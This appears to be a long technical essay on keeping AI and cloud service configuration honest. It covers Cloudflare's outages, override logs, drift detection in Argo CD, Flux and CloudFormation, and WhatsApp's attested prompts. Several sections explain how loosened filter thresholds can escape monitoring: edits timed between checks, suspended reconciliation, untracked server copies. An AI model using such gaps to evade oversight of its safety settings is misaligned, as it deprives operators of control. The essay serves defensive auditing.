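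The repairs caused an outage of their own. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to the rest of the internet. Staff used to remove old addresses by hand, and engineers wrote a task to automate this as part of the programme. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task was supposed to request only the blocks of addresses awaiting deletion. It left a value blank, so the database returned every block, and the task began deleting them all. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Restoring the last of them took until 23:03, just over five hours after the first withdrawals. (The post gives the total as 6 hours and 7 minutes, an hour longer than its own timeline.)

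There was no configuration drift in this case. The database was the authoritative record of customers' addresses, and Cloudflare's network applied its changes immediately, so comparing the two would have shown no difference at any point. Engineers needed an earlier copy of the record. Tuber and Trumic describe a plan to save snapshots of the database and release each one in stages, so that the network can return to a working snapshot when the database is wrong.

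Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that engineers are often tempted to leave old things in place because deleting them feels risky, but leaving them is risky too. Knight left Power Peg on its servers for nine years, and Cloudflare deleted too much when it tried to clean up.

On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the programme. A new system called Snapstone bundles configuration changes into packages, releases them in stages and can reverse them automatically. It can handle a data file like November's or a control flag like December's. If a server can't read a new file, it should now keep using the last good one. That file may be out of date, as with Facebook's cached settings, so the log should include the rejected file.

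The announcement says that internal changes now go out in stages "in most cases", which leaves some exceptions. It mentions an enforced global changelog but doesn't say whether emergency changes enter it automatically. The programme hasn't ended configuration errors. Tech Times reports that a fault in how Cloudflare assembled some security certificates kept some visitors from connecting to sites starting on 31 May 2026, and that the same kind of fault returned on 5 June, two days after engineers fixed the first one.

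### When to skip the stages

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter on the software industry, describes a pattern of global configuration errors causing large outages. But slow releases have drawbacks too. An operator that needs an hour to block a new attack leaves its customers exposed for that hour. Staged releases can also get stuck. Cloudflare's post on its server-configuration system explains that a failure stops the release by default, and that each stop blocks other changes until a person finds the cause.

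A simple calculation helps to compare the two. Suppose a threat does harm at a rate of $h$ per minute and staging delays the response by $T$ minutes. Suppose also that the change has a probability $p$ of being faulty, and that a faulty change released to everyone does harm at a rate of $L$ per minute for $d$ minutes. If staging would catch the fault, an instant release is better only when

$$hT > pLd$$

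Suppose users have found a way around an AI service's filter and are getting 50 harmful answers a minute. A fix is ready, but it has a 2% chance of breaking the filter completely, which would let through 400 harmful answers a minute for 25 minutes.

| Release | Expected harmful answers from delay or faults |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes of staging | 50 × 30 = 1,500 |
| Instant | 0.02 × 400 × 25 = 200 |
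| 3 minutes of staging | 50 × 3 = 150 |

Here a very short test is better than an instant release, which is much better than a long test. On 5 December, Cloudflare's alerts led it to declare an incident three minutes after the release, so a three-minute test would probably have been enough if it had included servers with the older software and websites with the standard rules. But like Meta's health checks, a short test of error rates would miss a loosened filter.

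Turning off Cloudflare's testing tool didn't directly protect anyone from the React flaw, so $h$ was close to zero and there was little reason to hurry. Operators could require the person using the fast path to name the harm that waiting would cause. They should still keep the path quick, because they also need it for repairs. In December the repair spread within about a minute, and Cloudflare spent most of the 25 minutes finding the cause and deciding what to do.

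### Emergency changes that leave a record

Operators often call their emergency procedures "break glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. At Cloudflare, these procedures give certain people extra access during a serious incident. In both 2025 outages, the company's own security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to reach 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026.

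Engineers who use backup access to bypass the normal tools may also bypass the normal logging, leaving the log incomplete. The emergency tool should write its own entry before it changes anything, and keep a local copy if the central log is down. Numbering the entries in order would make a missing one easy to spot when the local copies reach the central log.

An override also needs an expiry time, because people forget about temporary fixes once the incident is over. Suppose an AI operator runs 400 servers with a recorded safety threshold of 0.80, and an engineer lowers the threshold to 0.60 overnight to block more responses during an attack.

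| Time | Entry in the override log |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | Engineer A sets 0.60 for incident 311, expiring at 06:10 |
| 02:11 | 399 servers confirm 0.60, one does not reply |
| 02:14 | Engineer A takes the silent server out of service |
| 05:40 | Tool warns the on-call team that the override expires in 30 minutes |
| 05:55 | Engineer B extends it to 14:00 |
| 13:20 | Reviewed commit sets the threshold to 0.70 |
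| 13:25 | Tool removes the override, and all 400 servers confirm 0.70 |

Knight had no equivalent of the 02:11 entry. Without it, the silent server might have kept using 0.80 while everyone believed the fix was in place. The 05:40 warning matters because an expiry is itself a configuration change. If the override had lapsed at 06:10, the servers would have returned to 0.80 and the attack could have resumed while most of the staff were asleep. Requiring a second person to extend the override makes it harder for one engineer to make an emergency setting permanent. The operator also has to pause any program that automatically reverses manual changes, or it may restore 0.80 within minutes.

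Reviewers have to decide the next day whether to adopt the emergency value, replace it or drop it. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had worked around Cloudflare during the November outage, including who approved their emergency changes to DNS and routing and whether they have a plan to undo them. Reviewers should also ask why the change needed the fast path, since Cloudflare's engineers followed their standard procedure on 5 December and still caused an outage.

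In this example, the repository's history goes directly from 0.80 to 0.70, but the servers used 0.60 for more than 11 hours. An auditor would find that value only in the override log.

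## Continuous reconciliation: Argo CD, Flux and cloud drift detection

An override log lists only the changes engineers make with the tool that writes to it. Operators can find other changes through reconciliation, which means repeatedly comparing a service's running settings with its recorded ones. Argo CD and Flux are open-source programs that do this for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on a cluster of machines. Cloud providers offer similar checks for the resources they rent to customers.

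### The control loop

Argo CD and Flux both repeat four steps:

1. Fetch the recorded state, a set of files in a Git repository.
2. Read the live state from Kubernetes.
3. Work out the difference.
4. Report the difference or correct the live state.

According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, an operator can have Argo CD apply new commits automatically, but it won't correct edits made directly to the live cluster unless the operator also turns on an option called self-heal. By default, self-heal waits five seconds before trying to restore the recorded state, and the regular comparison between the live and recorded states runs every 120 seconds, plus a random delay of up to 60 seconds.

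Flux corrects manual edits as part of its normal operation. Flux's *Kustomization* reference page gives no default interval between checks, so the operator has to choose one. It should be at least 60 seconds, and the page's main example uses ten minutes. At each check, Kubernetes does a dry run to calculate what would change if Flux applied the recorded files. Flux applies a new commit as soon as it has fetched it, but a manual edit stays in place until the next check.

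### A manual edit to a threshold

Suppose a content filter's threshold is 0.80 in Git and is stored in the cluster in a ConfigMap, a Kubernetes object that holds settings. Flux checks the cluster at 10:00 and finds no difference from Git. At 10:02 an engineer loosens the filter by raising the threshold to 0.95 directly in the ConfigMap.

At 10:10 the dry run shows one difference, and Flux restores the value to 0.80. The ConfigMap held 0.95 for eight minutes, but the commit history does not record this. The correction may also have erased the last copy of that value, so the operator should save each difference before Flux removes it.

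Whether users got the looser filter depends on when the filter reads the ConfigMap. If it reads it only at startup, as some of Meta's services do, servers already running at 10:02 kept using 0.80. A server that started at 10:05 loaded 0.95 and keeps that value after Flux has repaired the ConfigMap. At 10:20 Flux compares the ConfigMap with Git again and finds that they match.

With self-heal off, Argo CD would leave the edit in the ConfigMap and mark the application "OutOfSync". It normally syncs each commit only once, so nothing more happens until somebody makes a new commit. If a colleague corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt three days later, syncing that commit also restores the threshold to 0.80. Users may notice that the filter has become stricter, but the only change in the history that day is the spelling correction.

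### The arithmetic of polling

A short override can begin and end between two checks. Suppose a program reads the live settings every $T$ seconds, and an override lasting $d$ seconds starts at a random point in that cycle. The wait until the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $T$ seconds, and the program finds the override only if the wait is shorter than $d$. The chance of finding it is therefore

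$$P = \min(1,\ d/T)$$

A program that checks every 180 seconds has a one-in-three chance of detecting a 60-second override. At 1,000 requests a second, that override affects 60,000 requests. Automatic correction lowers the average only to 50,000, because two-thirds of these overrides end before the next check, and the rest still last an average of 30 seconds before the program corrects them.

| Time between checks | Chance of finding a 60-second override | Average requests affected if an override lasts until the next check |
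|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 100% | 30,000 |
| 180 seconds | 33% | 90,000 |
| 10 minutes | 10% | 300,000 |
| 24 hours | 0.07% | 43.2 million |

Repeated overrides are easier to catch. If five 60-second overrides start at unrelated times, a program that checks every 180 seconds has an 87% chance of finding at least one. But someone who knows the schedule can make the edit just after a check and undo it before the next. A random delay doesn't necessarily prevent this. If the gap between checks varies from 120 to 180 seconds, an edit made and undone within two minutes after a check will still be missed.

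These figures apply to programs that read the live settings on a timer, as Flux does. Argo CD's FAQ describes its three-minute interval as the time between checks of the Git repository. Kubernetes can notify other programs when a live object changes, which would explain how self-heal can respond within seconds.

A monitoring program that subscribes to such events can catch changes made between checks. It would receive two records of the 60-second override, one when the threshold changed to 0.95 and one when it returned to 0.80. Each record has to include the new value, because the live setting may have changed again by the time the program reads it.

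Cloud audit services can deliver events out of order, as Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*. If the two records arrived in reverse, the monitoring program would treat 0.95 as the current value. It could also miss a record while offline. A regular check of the live value would correct the first mistake and reveal a missed edit if the new value was still there, so operators need both methods.

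### Settings that the loop misses

Argo CD and Flux compare Kubernetes objects with files that describe them. Many of an AI service's settings are somewhere else.

| Where the setting is | What the loop compares instead |
|---|---|
| A prompt in a database | The settings of the database server, if Git describes them |
| A flag value on a vendor's platform | The address that the program uses to reach the platform |
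| A field that the operator has told the loop to ignore | The other fields of the same object |
| The memory of a running program | The ConfigMap that the program read at startup |
| An object that isn't in the repository | Nothing |

The last row covers programs that serve users as well as forgotten test servers. Kubernetes can send traffic to any program that carries a particular label, so an engineer could start a second copy of the filter with that label and a threshold of 0.95. The copy would handle some of the users' requests, although every object described in Git would still match its description. Flux can delete objects it applied earlier if they have since been removed from Git, but it would not delete this copy because it never applied it.

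For values in memory, the operator needs remote attestation or other evidence from the server.

Ignored fields exist because automatic correction can conflict with other programs. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes a cluster with an autoscaler, a program that adjusts the number of copies of a service to match demand. The autoscaler kept reducing the service to fewer copies than Git specified, and Flux restored the higher number at every check. Each time, the cluster had to add a machine, then removed it when the autoscaler cut the number back. The repeated changes became a serious incident.

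In August 2026, Flux announced rules for ignoring individual fields. Before that, operators had to exclude the whole object from reconciliation or turn off correction for a group of objects. A team running an AI service might use such a rule for a threshold that another program recalculates every night. Flux would apply the value from Git when it created the object, then leave the field to the other program. If the team later committed a new threshold of 0.70, Flux would not apply it while the other program owned the field, even if the commit was signed and reviewed.

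Flux also keeps manual edits to an ignored field, and its command for previewing differences leaves the field out. An ignore rule that doesn't name specific objects applies to that field in every object in the group. Auditors should ask for the ignore rules early, because they list the settings for which Git may not be the record. They should also ask when anyone suspended Flux, because an engineer with enough access could suspend the checks, change a setting, change it back and resume the checks.

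### Drift detection in AWS CloudFormation

CloudFormation creates a group of AWS resources, called a stack, from a template that customers can keep in Git. When a customer requests a drift check, CloudFormation compares the resources with the template and reports the differences without correcting them. AWS's *Detect unmanaged configuration changes to stacks and resources with drift detection* describes several limits of these checks.

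CloudFormation checks for drift only in properties the customer has set explicitly. If a template leaves a setting at its default, an employee can change it in the console and CloudFormation will not report the drift. AWS advises customers to write out any default they want CloudFormation to check.

CloudFormation also cannot compare the source code of functions on Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs. If the filter's fallback threshold is in that code, someone could raise it from 0.90 to 0.99 and the drift report would not change. The check skips stacks nested inside other stacks, which customers have to check separately. CloudFormation can also report drift where there is none, such as when a template specifies 1024 MB and AWS returns 1 GB.

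AWS's *Resource type support* lists Bedrock guardrails and stored prompts among the resources that CloudFormation can check for drift. CloudFormation can't check a Bedrock knowledge base, which supplies a model with documents to use when it answers. Someone could therefore change which documents the model uses without CloudFormation reporting drift in that knowledge base.

CloudFormation's summary status for a stack can be misleading. CloudFormation marks a resource it can't check as "NOT_CHECKED", but it marks a stack made up entirely of such resources as "IN_SYNC". AWS's *cloudformation-stack-drift-detection-check*, a ready-made monitoring rule, treats every "IN_SYNC" stack as compliant. An auditor who receives a page of compliant stacks should ask how many resources CloudFormation compared.

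The rule runs periodically and after configuration changes, but the only resource type it lists is the stack, so a direct edit to a guardrail may go unchecked until the next periodic run. Each drift check can take several minutes, and the whole rule stops after 15 minutes, possibly before reaching every stack. The rule could easily miss an override that lasts only 60 seconds.

### What AWS recommends for prompts

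For companies that run AI agents, AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends a "parallel track" for system prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions, because companies often keep these where CloudFormation doesn't manage them. Its examples of drift include a guardrail flag changed during an incident and an experimental override that was never reverted.

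The parallel track starts with a versioned store that restricts who can edit it. Each production change needs a written reason and a sign-off, and the store sends a notification when something changes. The company also takes regular snapshots of its development, test and production environments and compares them. Any difference that an approved change doesn't explain should trigger an alert.

Comparing environments with each other won't reveal an unapproved prompt if an engineer puts it in all three, because the snapshots will match. The company also has to compare each snapshot with the approved version in the store. The guidance doesn't specify how often to take snapshots, and a nightly one would almost certainly miss a change that lasted one minute.

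Under the guidance, unauthorised changes should be detected and corrected automatically. On the accompanying maturity scale, AWS puts automatic detection at level three of five and automatic restoration of approved settings at level four. This order is sensible because an operator that doesn't yet know which people and programs legitimately edit its settings is likely to reverse changes it needs.

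### NSync: updating the code to match

An operator that finds drift can change production to match the record or change the record to match production. NSync, a research system by Yang and colleagues, automates the second option. It works with Terraform, which, like CloudFormation, creates cloud resources from files. The researchers found in interviews at a major cloud provider that engineers bypass those files when they need to fix incidents quickly, try out performance settings or turn on extra logging while debugging.

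All of these changes reach the cloud as requests to the provider's API, whether an engineer clicks a button or runs a script. NSync reads the requests from AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, and discards read-only ones. A language model labels each remaining request as a create, delete, update, attach or detach operation. NSync then removes operations that cancel out and has an AI agent edit the Terraform files. The agent can't safely test its edit on live resources, so it repeatedly compares the edited files with the state of the cloud and reviews its own changes.

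The test used five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources each. The researchers created 372 drift scenarios, mostly from AWS's instructions for routine maintenance. They deployed each change from a separate copy of the project, so they knew what the files should contain. An edit passed only if Terraform found nothing left to change, apart from registering resources that already existed.

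| Share of scenarios solved | Basic agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| On a single attempt, averaged over three runs | 49% | 80% |
| By at least one of three attempts | 71% | 97% |

Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models would probably do better. NSync's advantage came largely from its tool for reporting differences. On one project, removing that tool cut the three-attempt success rate from 98% to 60%. The basic agent relied on Terraform's report, which treats the files as correct, and sometimes concluded that it should undo the change in production.

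The 97% figure is less useful to an operator than it looks. The researchers could tell which of three attempts was right by comparing them with the correct files, which an operator dealing with real drift doesn't have. About one in five single attempts failed, so an engineer would need to review every edit.

NSync also can't distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. It treats every change as one that belongs in the files, and Yang and colleagues leave it to future work to separate drift that should be kept from drift that should be reverted. The test therefore measured how accurately NSync copied changes, and an unapproved change counted as a success if it was copied perfectly.

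The repository's history can be incomplete even when its files match the cloud exactly. NSync looks for changes that remain at the end of the period it examines. If an engineer set a threshold to 0.95 and restored 0.80 a minute later, the files would already match the cloud and NSync would have nothing to add. It also removes timestamps from the requests before the model labels them. If an edit made at 10:00 entered the repository at 15:00, the commit's timestamp would be five hours late. An operator using such a system should copy the time and account from CloudTrail into the commit message.

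### Correcting production or the record

CloudFormation now supports both choices. In November 2025, AWS introduced drift-aware change sets, which preview a deployment by comparing the new template, the last deployed template and the actual resources (AWS, 2025). The standard preview compares only the two templates, so it can't show that a deployment will overwrite an emergency fix.

AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* explains that the customer can overwrite the drifted value or edit the template to match it. Editing the template clears the drift status without changing the resource. If a deployment fails, CloudFormation restores the resources to their actual state before the deployment, including any unrecorded edits. This preserves an emergency fix, but it could also bring back an unapproved threshold.

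Correcting production restores the approved value, and an engineer who wants a different one has to propose it. But the unrecorded value may be there for a good reason. For example, reversing an emergency change that tightened the filter could let an attack resume.

Correcting the record avoids that danger but can legitimise a change that nobody approved. Suppose an employee raises the threshold to 0.95 in a console because customers are complaining about blocked messages. That night a program proposes a commit titled "Match threshold to production". The reviewer sees that the service has been running without errors and approves the commit. The repository now matches the service, so the drift alerts stop. The history contains a signed, reviewed commit for 0.95, although the reviewer never considered whether the filter should be that loose.

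For a safety threshold, the loop's first response can reasonably depend on the direction of the change. It could immediately reverse an edit that loosens the filter, but leave a tightening edit in place and alert the on-call engineer. Tightening also does harm if it blocks people who need help, so somebody has to review that edit within hours. The operator would have to build this rule, because Argo CD and Flux check only whether values differ, not which one is safer.

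Whichever value the operator keeps, it also needs a record of the value that ran. Committing 0.95 to a settings file that Flux reads would deploy it again, so the record belongs in a separate log of observed values: "0.95 in the ConfigMap from 10:02 to 10:10, set by engineer A, no approval, Flux restored 0.80, one server started during that time."

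## Attesting prompts and thresholds: WhatsApp Private Processing

Flux and Argo CD can't read the threshold in a running server's memory, but remote attestation can provide some evidence of it. It lets someone elsewhere check the processor's signed statement of what the server has loaded, without trusting the operator. Meta uses remote attestation for some of WhatsApp's AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, and the attestation covers prompts and thresholds as well as software.

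WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, which normally keeps Meta from reading them, but a language model on a server needs readable text. Meta therefore built Private Processing, a group of servers designed to process messages without letting even Meta's own engineers see them. Meta promised in *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that independent researchers would be able to verify the system continuously. The technical details are in its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), whose third version dates from October 2026.

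Meta also hired two security firms to audit the summary feature before its launch, and gave both access to its source code. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, report on 115 person-days of work for NCC Group. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, report on 12 engineer-weeks for Trail of Bits. Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that malicious instructions added to a prompt could make the model leak a conversation, so protecting the software alone would not be enough.

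### From the processor to the prompt

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. In Private Processing, each TEE contains a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a physical one called the host. An AMD processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory to keep the host from reading it. The language models also use NVIDIA graphics chips, which have their own protections.

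A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software and data loaded into a TEE. In Private Processing, the processor measures only the lowest layer, and each layer then checks the next:

1. A security processor inside the AMD chip hashes the firmware, the operating system's kernel, a small start-up file system and the kernel's command line.
2. The start-up file system contains the expected hash of the main file system, and checks it.
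3. If the machine has an NVIDIA chip, software in the TEE compares that chip's signed report with NVIDIA's reference values. If they differ, the machine shuts down.
4. A package loader in the main file system takes the application's container, a package of programs and settings, from the host and checks its hash.
5. An attestation agent, also in the main file system, checks the log proofs for the container and for other files that the machine loads separately, such as prompts.

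The first step produces the launch digest, which in simplified form is

$$M = H(\text{firmware} \,\|\, \text{kernel} \,\|\, \text{start-up files} \,\|\, \text{command line})$$

The start-up files include the hash of the main file system, so changing even one character of the loader or the agent would change $M$. $M$ does not depend on the prompt, and the phone receives the evidence about the prompt separately when it connects.

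The phone begins by sending a random number, called a nonce. The agent creates a new pair of keys for the connection and puts together a bundle $B$, which contains the nonce, the processor's certificates and the log proofs for the software, prompts and other files. The security processor then signs four things:

$$S = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(M,\ v,\ H(pk),\ H(B)\big)$$

Here $k$ is a signing key specific to that chip, $v$ lists its firmware versions and $pk$ is the new public key. WhatsApp contains AMD's root key, so the phone can verify that $k$ belongs to a genuine AMD processor. Signing $H(pk)$ ties the encrypted connection to the machine that $M$ describes. The nonce prevents anyone from replaying an old attestation. Signing $H(B)$ prevents anyone between the server and the phone from swapping one prompt's proof for another's.

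The hardware therefore attests to the agent, which in turn attests to the prompt. As with flag evaluation logs, a bug could make the agent report the wrong file under a valid signature. But here eligible researchers can look for the bug, since Meta releases its software images to them and $M$ identifies which image was running. The attestation also shows only that the machine loaded a prompt. Whether the machine used that prompt for a particular message depends on the container's code, which researchers can also examine.

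### How a threshold gets into the log

Cloudflare keeps the transparency log. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the log's entries include hashes of the model's prompts. Meta publishes each kind of file in its own section of the log, called a namespace. Meta lists `prod.pc.orchestrator.prompt` for prompts and `prod.pc.orchestrator.integrity_rules` for "thresholds for integrity checks". The orchestrator is the program that receives a request from the phone and passes it to the models. Meta generally uses "integrity" to mean enforcing its content rules, so these are probably safety thresholds. Other namespaces cover the models, a database for the integrity checks and a list of trending topics.

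Suppose an engineer wants to raise the threshold in the file from 0.80 to 0.95. Under Meta's release process, she archives the new file and sends its hash to Cloudflare. Cloudflare adds the hash to the log with the time and a serial number, called an epoch, and returns a signed statement, the transparency proof. Meta stores the proof with the file, and the host supplies both to the TEE.

Cloudflare receives only the hash, so its signature doesn't mean that 0.95 is sensible or that a second person at Meta approved it. Anyone with permission to submit hashes can get a signature, and Bakos Lang and colleagues advise Meta to give that permission to only a few people.

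The engineer could also try to introduce 0.95 without logging it.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Edit the threshold file on the host | The file no longer matches its proof, so the TEE rejects it |
| Change the TEE's software to skip that check | The launch digest changes, and the new digest has no proof |
| Run the changed software on an ordinary server | The server can't produce a valid AMD signature |
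| Log the new file, then deploy it | Phones accept the server, and the log has an entry |

### Why the phone has to refuse

A server with altered software could still run, but phones would not use it. Before sending any messages, WhatsApp checks the AMD signature, the nonce and every proof that its built-in policy requires, and it closes the connection if any check fails. Hess and colleagues confirmed that the app does not connect to TEEs that show evidence of tampering.

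That refusal ties the log to the running service. xAI could run one prompt while publishing another because nothing in users' apps depended on the published prompt. In Private Processing, a server with an unlogged prompt receives no messages, even if Meta skipped the log by accident. Chrome's refusal of unlogged certificates has the same effect, as does the check Apple's devices make before using Private Cloud Compute servers.

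The phone directly checks only the orchestrator, which then checks the machines that run the models. The phone can rely on those checks because it has verified the orchestrator's software. With each request, the phone sends the time, the minimum firmware versions it accepts and the log-signing keys it trusts. The orchestrator combines these with its own policy and applies the stricter rule.

Fallback values are less of a problem here than on a flag platform. A default written into the container's code is part of a logged image, so a server that uses it is still running logged code. If a required proof is missing, the feature stops working, whereas an OpenFeature flag call would return its default. Meta can be this strict because losing message summaries for an hour is only a nuisance, but an operator whose chatbot handles emergency calls might choose differently.

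The weak point is that Meta also writes the app. If a future version of WhatsApp accepted servers without proofs, the log would look the same but would no longer constrain anything. Researchers could discover the change by analysing the published app, although Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that this takes significant work because the source code isn't public. The review by Hess and colleagues excluded an attack in which different users receive different versions of the app.

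### Expiry and revocation

A proof shows that Cloudflare signed a file at some point, perhaps long ago. Meta therefore treats a file as valid only if it meets five conditions:

1. The file belongs to a trusted namespace.
2. Its timestamp is recent enough for that namespace, according to a trusted clock.
3. Its transparency proof has a valid signature from a trusted key.
4. The verifier has a valid revocation list, which names the files Meta has withdrawn.
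5. The file is not on that list.

The expiry period depends on how often Meta expects to release a new version. Meta updates the basic system image weekly, so each version stays valid for weeks, while models stay valid for months. The white paper gives no period for prompts or thresholds.

Several versions can be valid at the same time. Suppose threshold files expire after 30 days, and Meta logs 0.80 on 1 October, 0.95 on 10 October and 0.70 on 15 October. On 20 October, a phone would accept a server using any of the three. If two versions of the prompt were also valid, servers could use six combinations. The log would list every value, but it wouldn't show which one a given server was using or whether 0.95 had ever run.

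Overlap is useful during an ordinary update, when Meta starts new virtual machines, redirects traffic to them and then shuts down the old ones. But it is a risk if 0.95 was a mistake, because the file remains acceptable until it expires unless Meta revokes it.

Revocation takes time as well. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list lasts 24 hours. If the list signed at 12:00 revokes the 0.95 file, the 09:00 list without that revocation remains valid until 09:00 the next day. The server supplies the list to the phone, so a host that withheld the newer list could keep using 0.95 for up to 21 more hours. Even without bad intent, the delay could be almost as long, because the white paper also describes servers as refreshing their lists daily.

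Under the fourth condition, if Cloudflare stopped signing revocation lists, the last one would expire within a day, and phones would then refuse every server.

All of this depends on an accurate clock, because a dishonest host could set a virtual machine's clock back to make an expired file look current. To prevent this, the machine gets an authenticated time when it starts and then counts forward with an AMD processor timer that the host cannot influence. If the phone's clock is ahead, the orchestrator uses the phone's time instead.

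### What outsiders can check

Researchers can inspect Meta's programs, revocation lists and the identities of its authorised machines, but models and system prompts remain private. The white paper's list of file types doesn't include threshold files, so it is unclear whether researchers can read them.

Someone watching the log could see that Meta had registered a new prompt, but not whether the edit corrected a comma or removed a safety rule. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the prompts and found them all fit for purpose. They describe one for short conversations, one for long conversations and one for a model that checks whether summaries meet Meta's standards. Their opinion applies only to the texts they read. They recommended a fixed procedure for repeated reviews, and suggested that Meta deposit the private files with a third party so that Meta could later prove what the TEEs had run. The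 2026 white paper still describes those files as "maintained internally".

A hash hides a long prompt well but may not hide a short settings file. If a threshold file contained a single number from 0.00 to 1.00 in a known format, there would be only 101 possible files. Anyone could hash all of them and see which hash matched the one in the log. A real file probably contains more than one threshold, which makes guessing harder.

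People could also use the hashes to settle arguments about a leaked prompt. With Grok, they had to compare copies and judge which was closest to the original. A leaked copy of a WhatsApp prompt file should match its logged hash. A copy obtained by asking the model would probably not match, because a difference of even one comma changes the hash.

Outside researchers can get access to the programs late. Meta may hold back an image that contains a security fix under embargo, typically for up to 90 days. Since the basic system image is valid for only a few weeks, a version could go into service and expire before any of them had seen it. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay and, where an embargo made that impossible, pay an independent reviewer to examine the change and report publicly.

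### A log without a Merkle tree

Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries into one root hash. Readers who have an old root can check that a given entry is present and that nobody has rewritten earlier ones. Cloudflare's log for Meta is a simple list, as Meta acknowledges in a footnote. Bakos Lang and colleagues had criticised Meta's documents for referring to "inclusion proofs", a term readers would associate with a Merkle tree, and the white paper still uses the term once.

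The phone receives Cloudflare's signature but no proof that everyone else can see the entry. If Cloudflare signed a hash but left it out of the public list, phones would still accept the file.

The epoch is a modest safeguard. It increases by one with every signature, so a reader who finds entries 5,011 and 5,013 knows that one is missing. If Cloudflare gave the number 5,012 to two files and published only one, detecting it would depend on people saving proofs from phones and comparing them with the list.

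Hess and colleagues listed the reliance on one honest party as an informational finding, and Meta left it unresolved. Their review also excluded collusion between employees of Meta and Cloudflare. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so users' ultimate protection is the damage to Cloudflare's reputation if it were caught cheating.

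### What the audits found

NCC Group made 21 findings. By the end of its review, Meta had fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and still planned to work on the last one. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 28 findings, of which eight are high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Meta fully resolved 16 of these and partly resolved four. The remaining eight were of low or informational severity.

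Several findings concerned the link between the log and the running servers.

| Weakness in early 2025 | Meta's fix | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Old software images never expired | Time limits on proofs | Older versions stay valid until they expire |
| An attacker could reuse a stolen attestation | Each attestation includes the phone's nonce | An attacker who controls a running TEE can still pass the check |
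| The system did not enforce namespaces | Phones require the right namespace for each file | Researchers have to watch every namespace |
| Attestation did not show whose machine was running | A public log of authorised machines | Stronger proof of a machine's identity is still planned |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the images from source code | Release of the finished images | Full rebuilding is still not possible |

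The first of these weaknesses was the missing freshness check. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that phones and TEEs accepted any image with a valid Cloudflare signature, whatever its age. If researchers discovered a flaw in an old image, an attacker could have kept running it until Meta updated the app, and updates can take up to three months to reach users' phones. When the team retested the system in April 2025, every type of file had a 90-day limit. With weekly releases, that would still have left about 13 system images valid at once. The later change to a limit of weeks reduced that number considerably.

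An attestation could also be reused, even if the image was up to date. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains that someone who broke into a TEE once could have copied its attestation and keys, then impersonated the service from another machine indefinitely. Every attestation now includes a new nonce from the phone, so an old copy fails the check.

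Even a complete log can be of little use if some entries are in namespaces nobody thinks to check. According to Hess and colleagues, the lack of namespace enforcement was one of several problems that would have kept researchers from finding all the images that handled users' data.

Their report is inconsistent about one finding in that group, which concerns how Meta hashed private files. The summary describes it as resolved, but the table of findings marks it unresolved, and the totals match the table. According to its title, these hashes "do not preserve file structure". If so, someone might be able to rearrange the files in a private package without changing its hash. Prompts are private files, so Meta should clarify whether it has fixed this.

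Both audits covered message summaries as they worked in early 2025. The 2026 white paper also describes web search and a way to protect live audio or video, and neither team reviewed those.

### Configuration loaded after the measurement

Both teams found that Meta's servers read some configuration that the attestation didn't cover. When a virtual machine started, it loaded a file of environment variables, which are named values that programs read while running. Trail of Bits explains that the machine loaded this file after the processor had taken its measurement. A malicious insider could have used the file to make the TEE run extra code, and the attestation would still have been valid.

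Hess and colleagues rated the problem high severity. Bakos Lang and colleagues, apparently looking at the same file, rated it low risk because they were concerned with changes to network addresses and port numbers. But they rated expiry a medium risk, while Hess and colleagues rated it informational. An operator that fixed only the serious findings of one audit could have left one of these gaps open.

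Meta decided not to add the variables to the measurement because they describe its internal network and may change quickly. The TEE now accepts only a fixed list of variable names. Each value can have at most 50 characters, all letters, digits or a few harmless symbols.

These limits restrict the damage a value can do, but they don't create a record of the value. Meta could change a port number at noon and change it back at one o'clock without either change appearing in Cloudflare's log. That is reasonable for a port number but would not be for a threshold, because 0.95 is as short and harmless-looking as 0.80.

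Another unmeasured input was the set of tables the host supplies to describe the machine's hardware. False tables could have exposed the TEE's memory. Meta added a start-up program that checks the tables, so tampering with them now changes the measurement and phones can detect it.

### Settings that remain outside

The white paper says that Meta measures and logs all "security-critical" files from outside the TEE, so Meta decides which files count as critical. The measurement still omits several settings that can affect a user's result.

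| Setting | Who controls it | What limits or records it |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses and ports | Meta | Rules on permitted names and characters |
| Which valid server gets a request | Meta | Anonymous routing |
| Keys for anonymous routing | Meta, with Fastly distributing them | A signature and an expiry date |
| Which search engine the service uses | Meta | The answer lists its sources |
| Whether web search is on | The user | The phone can record the choice |

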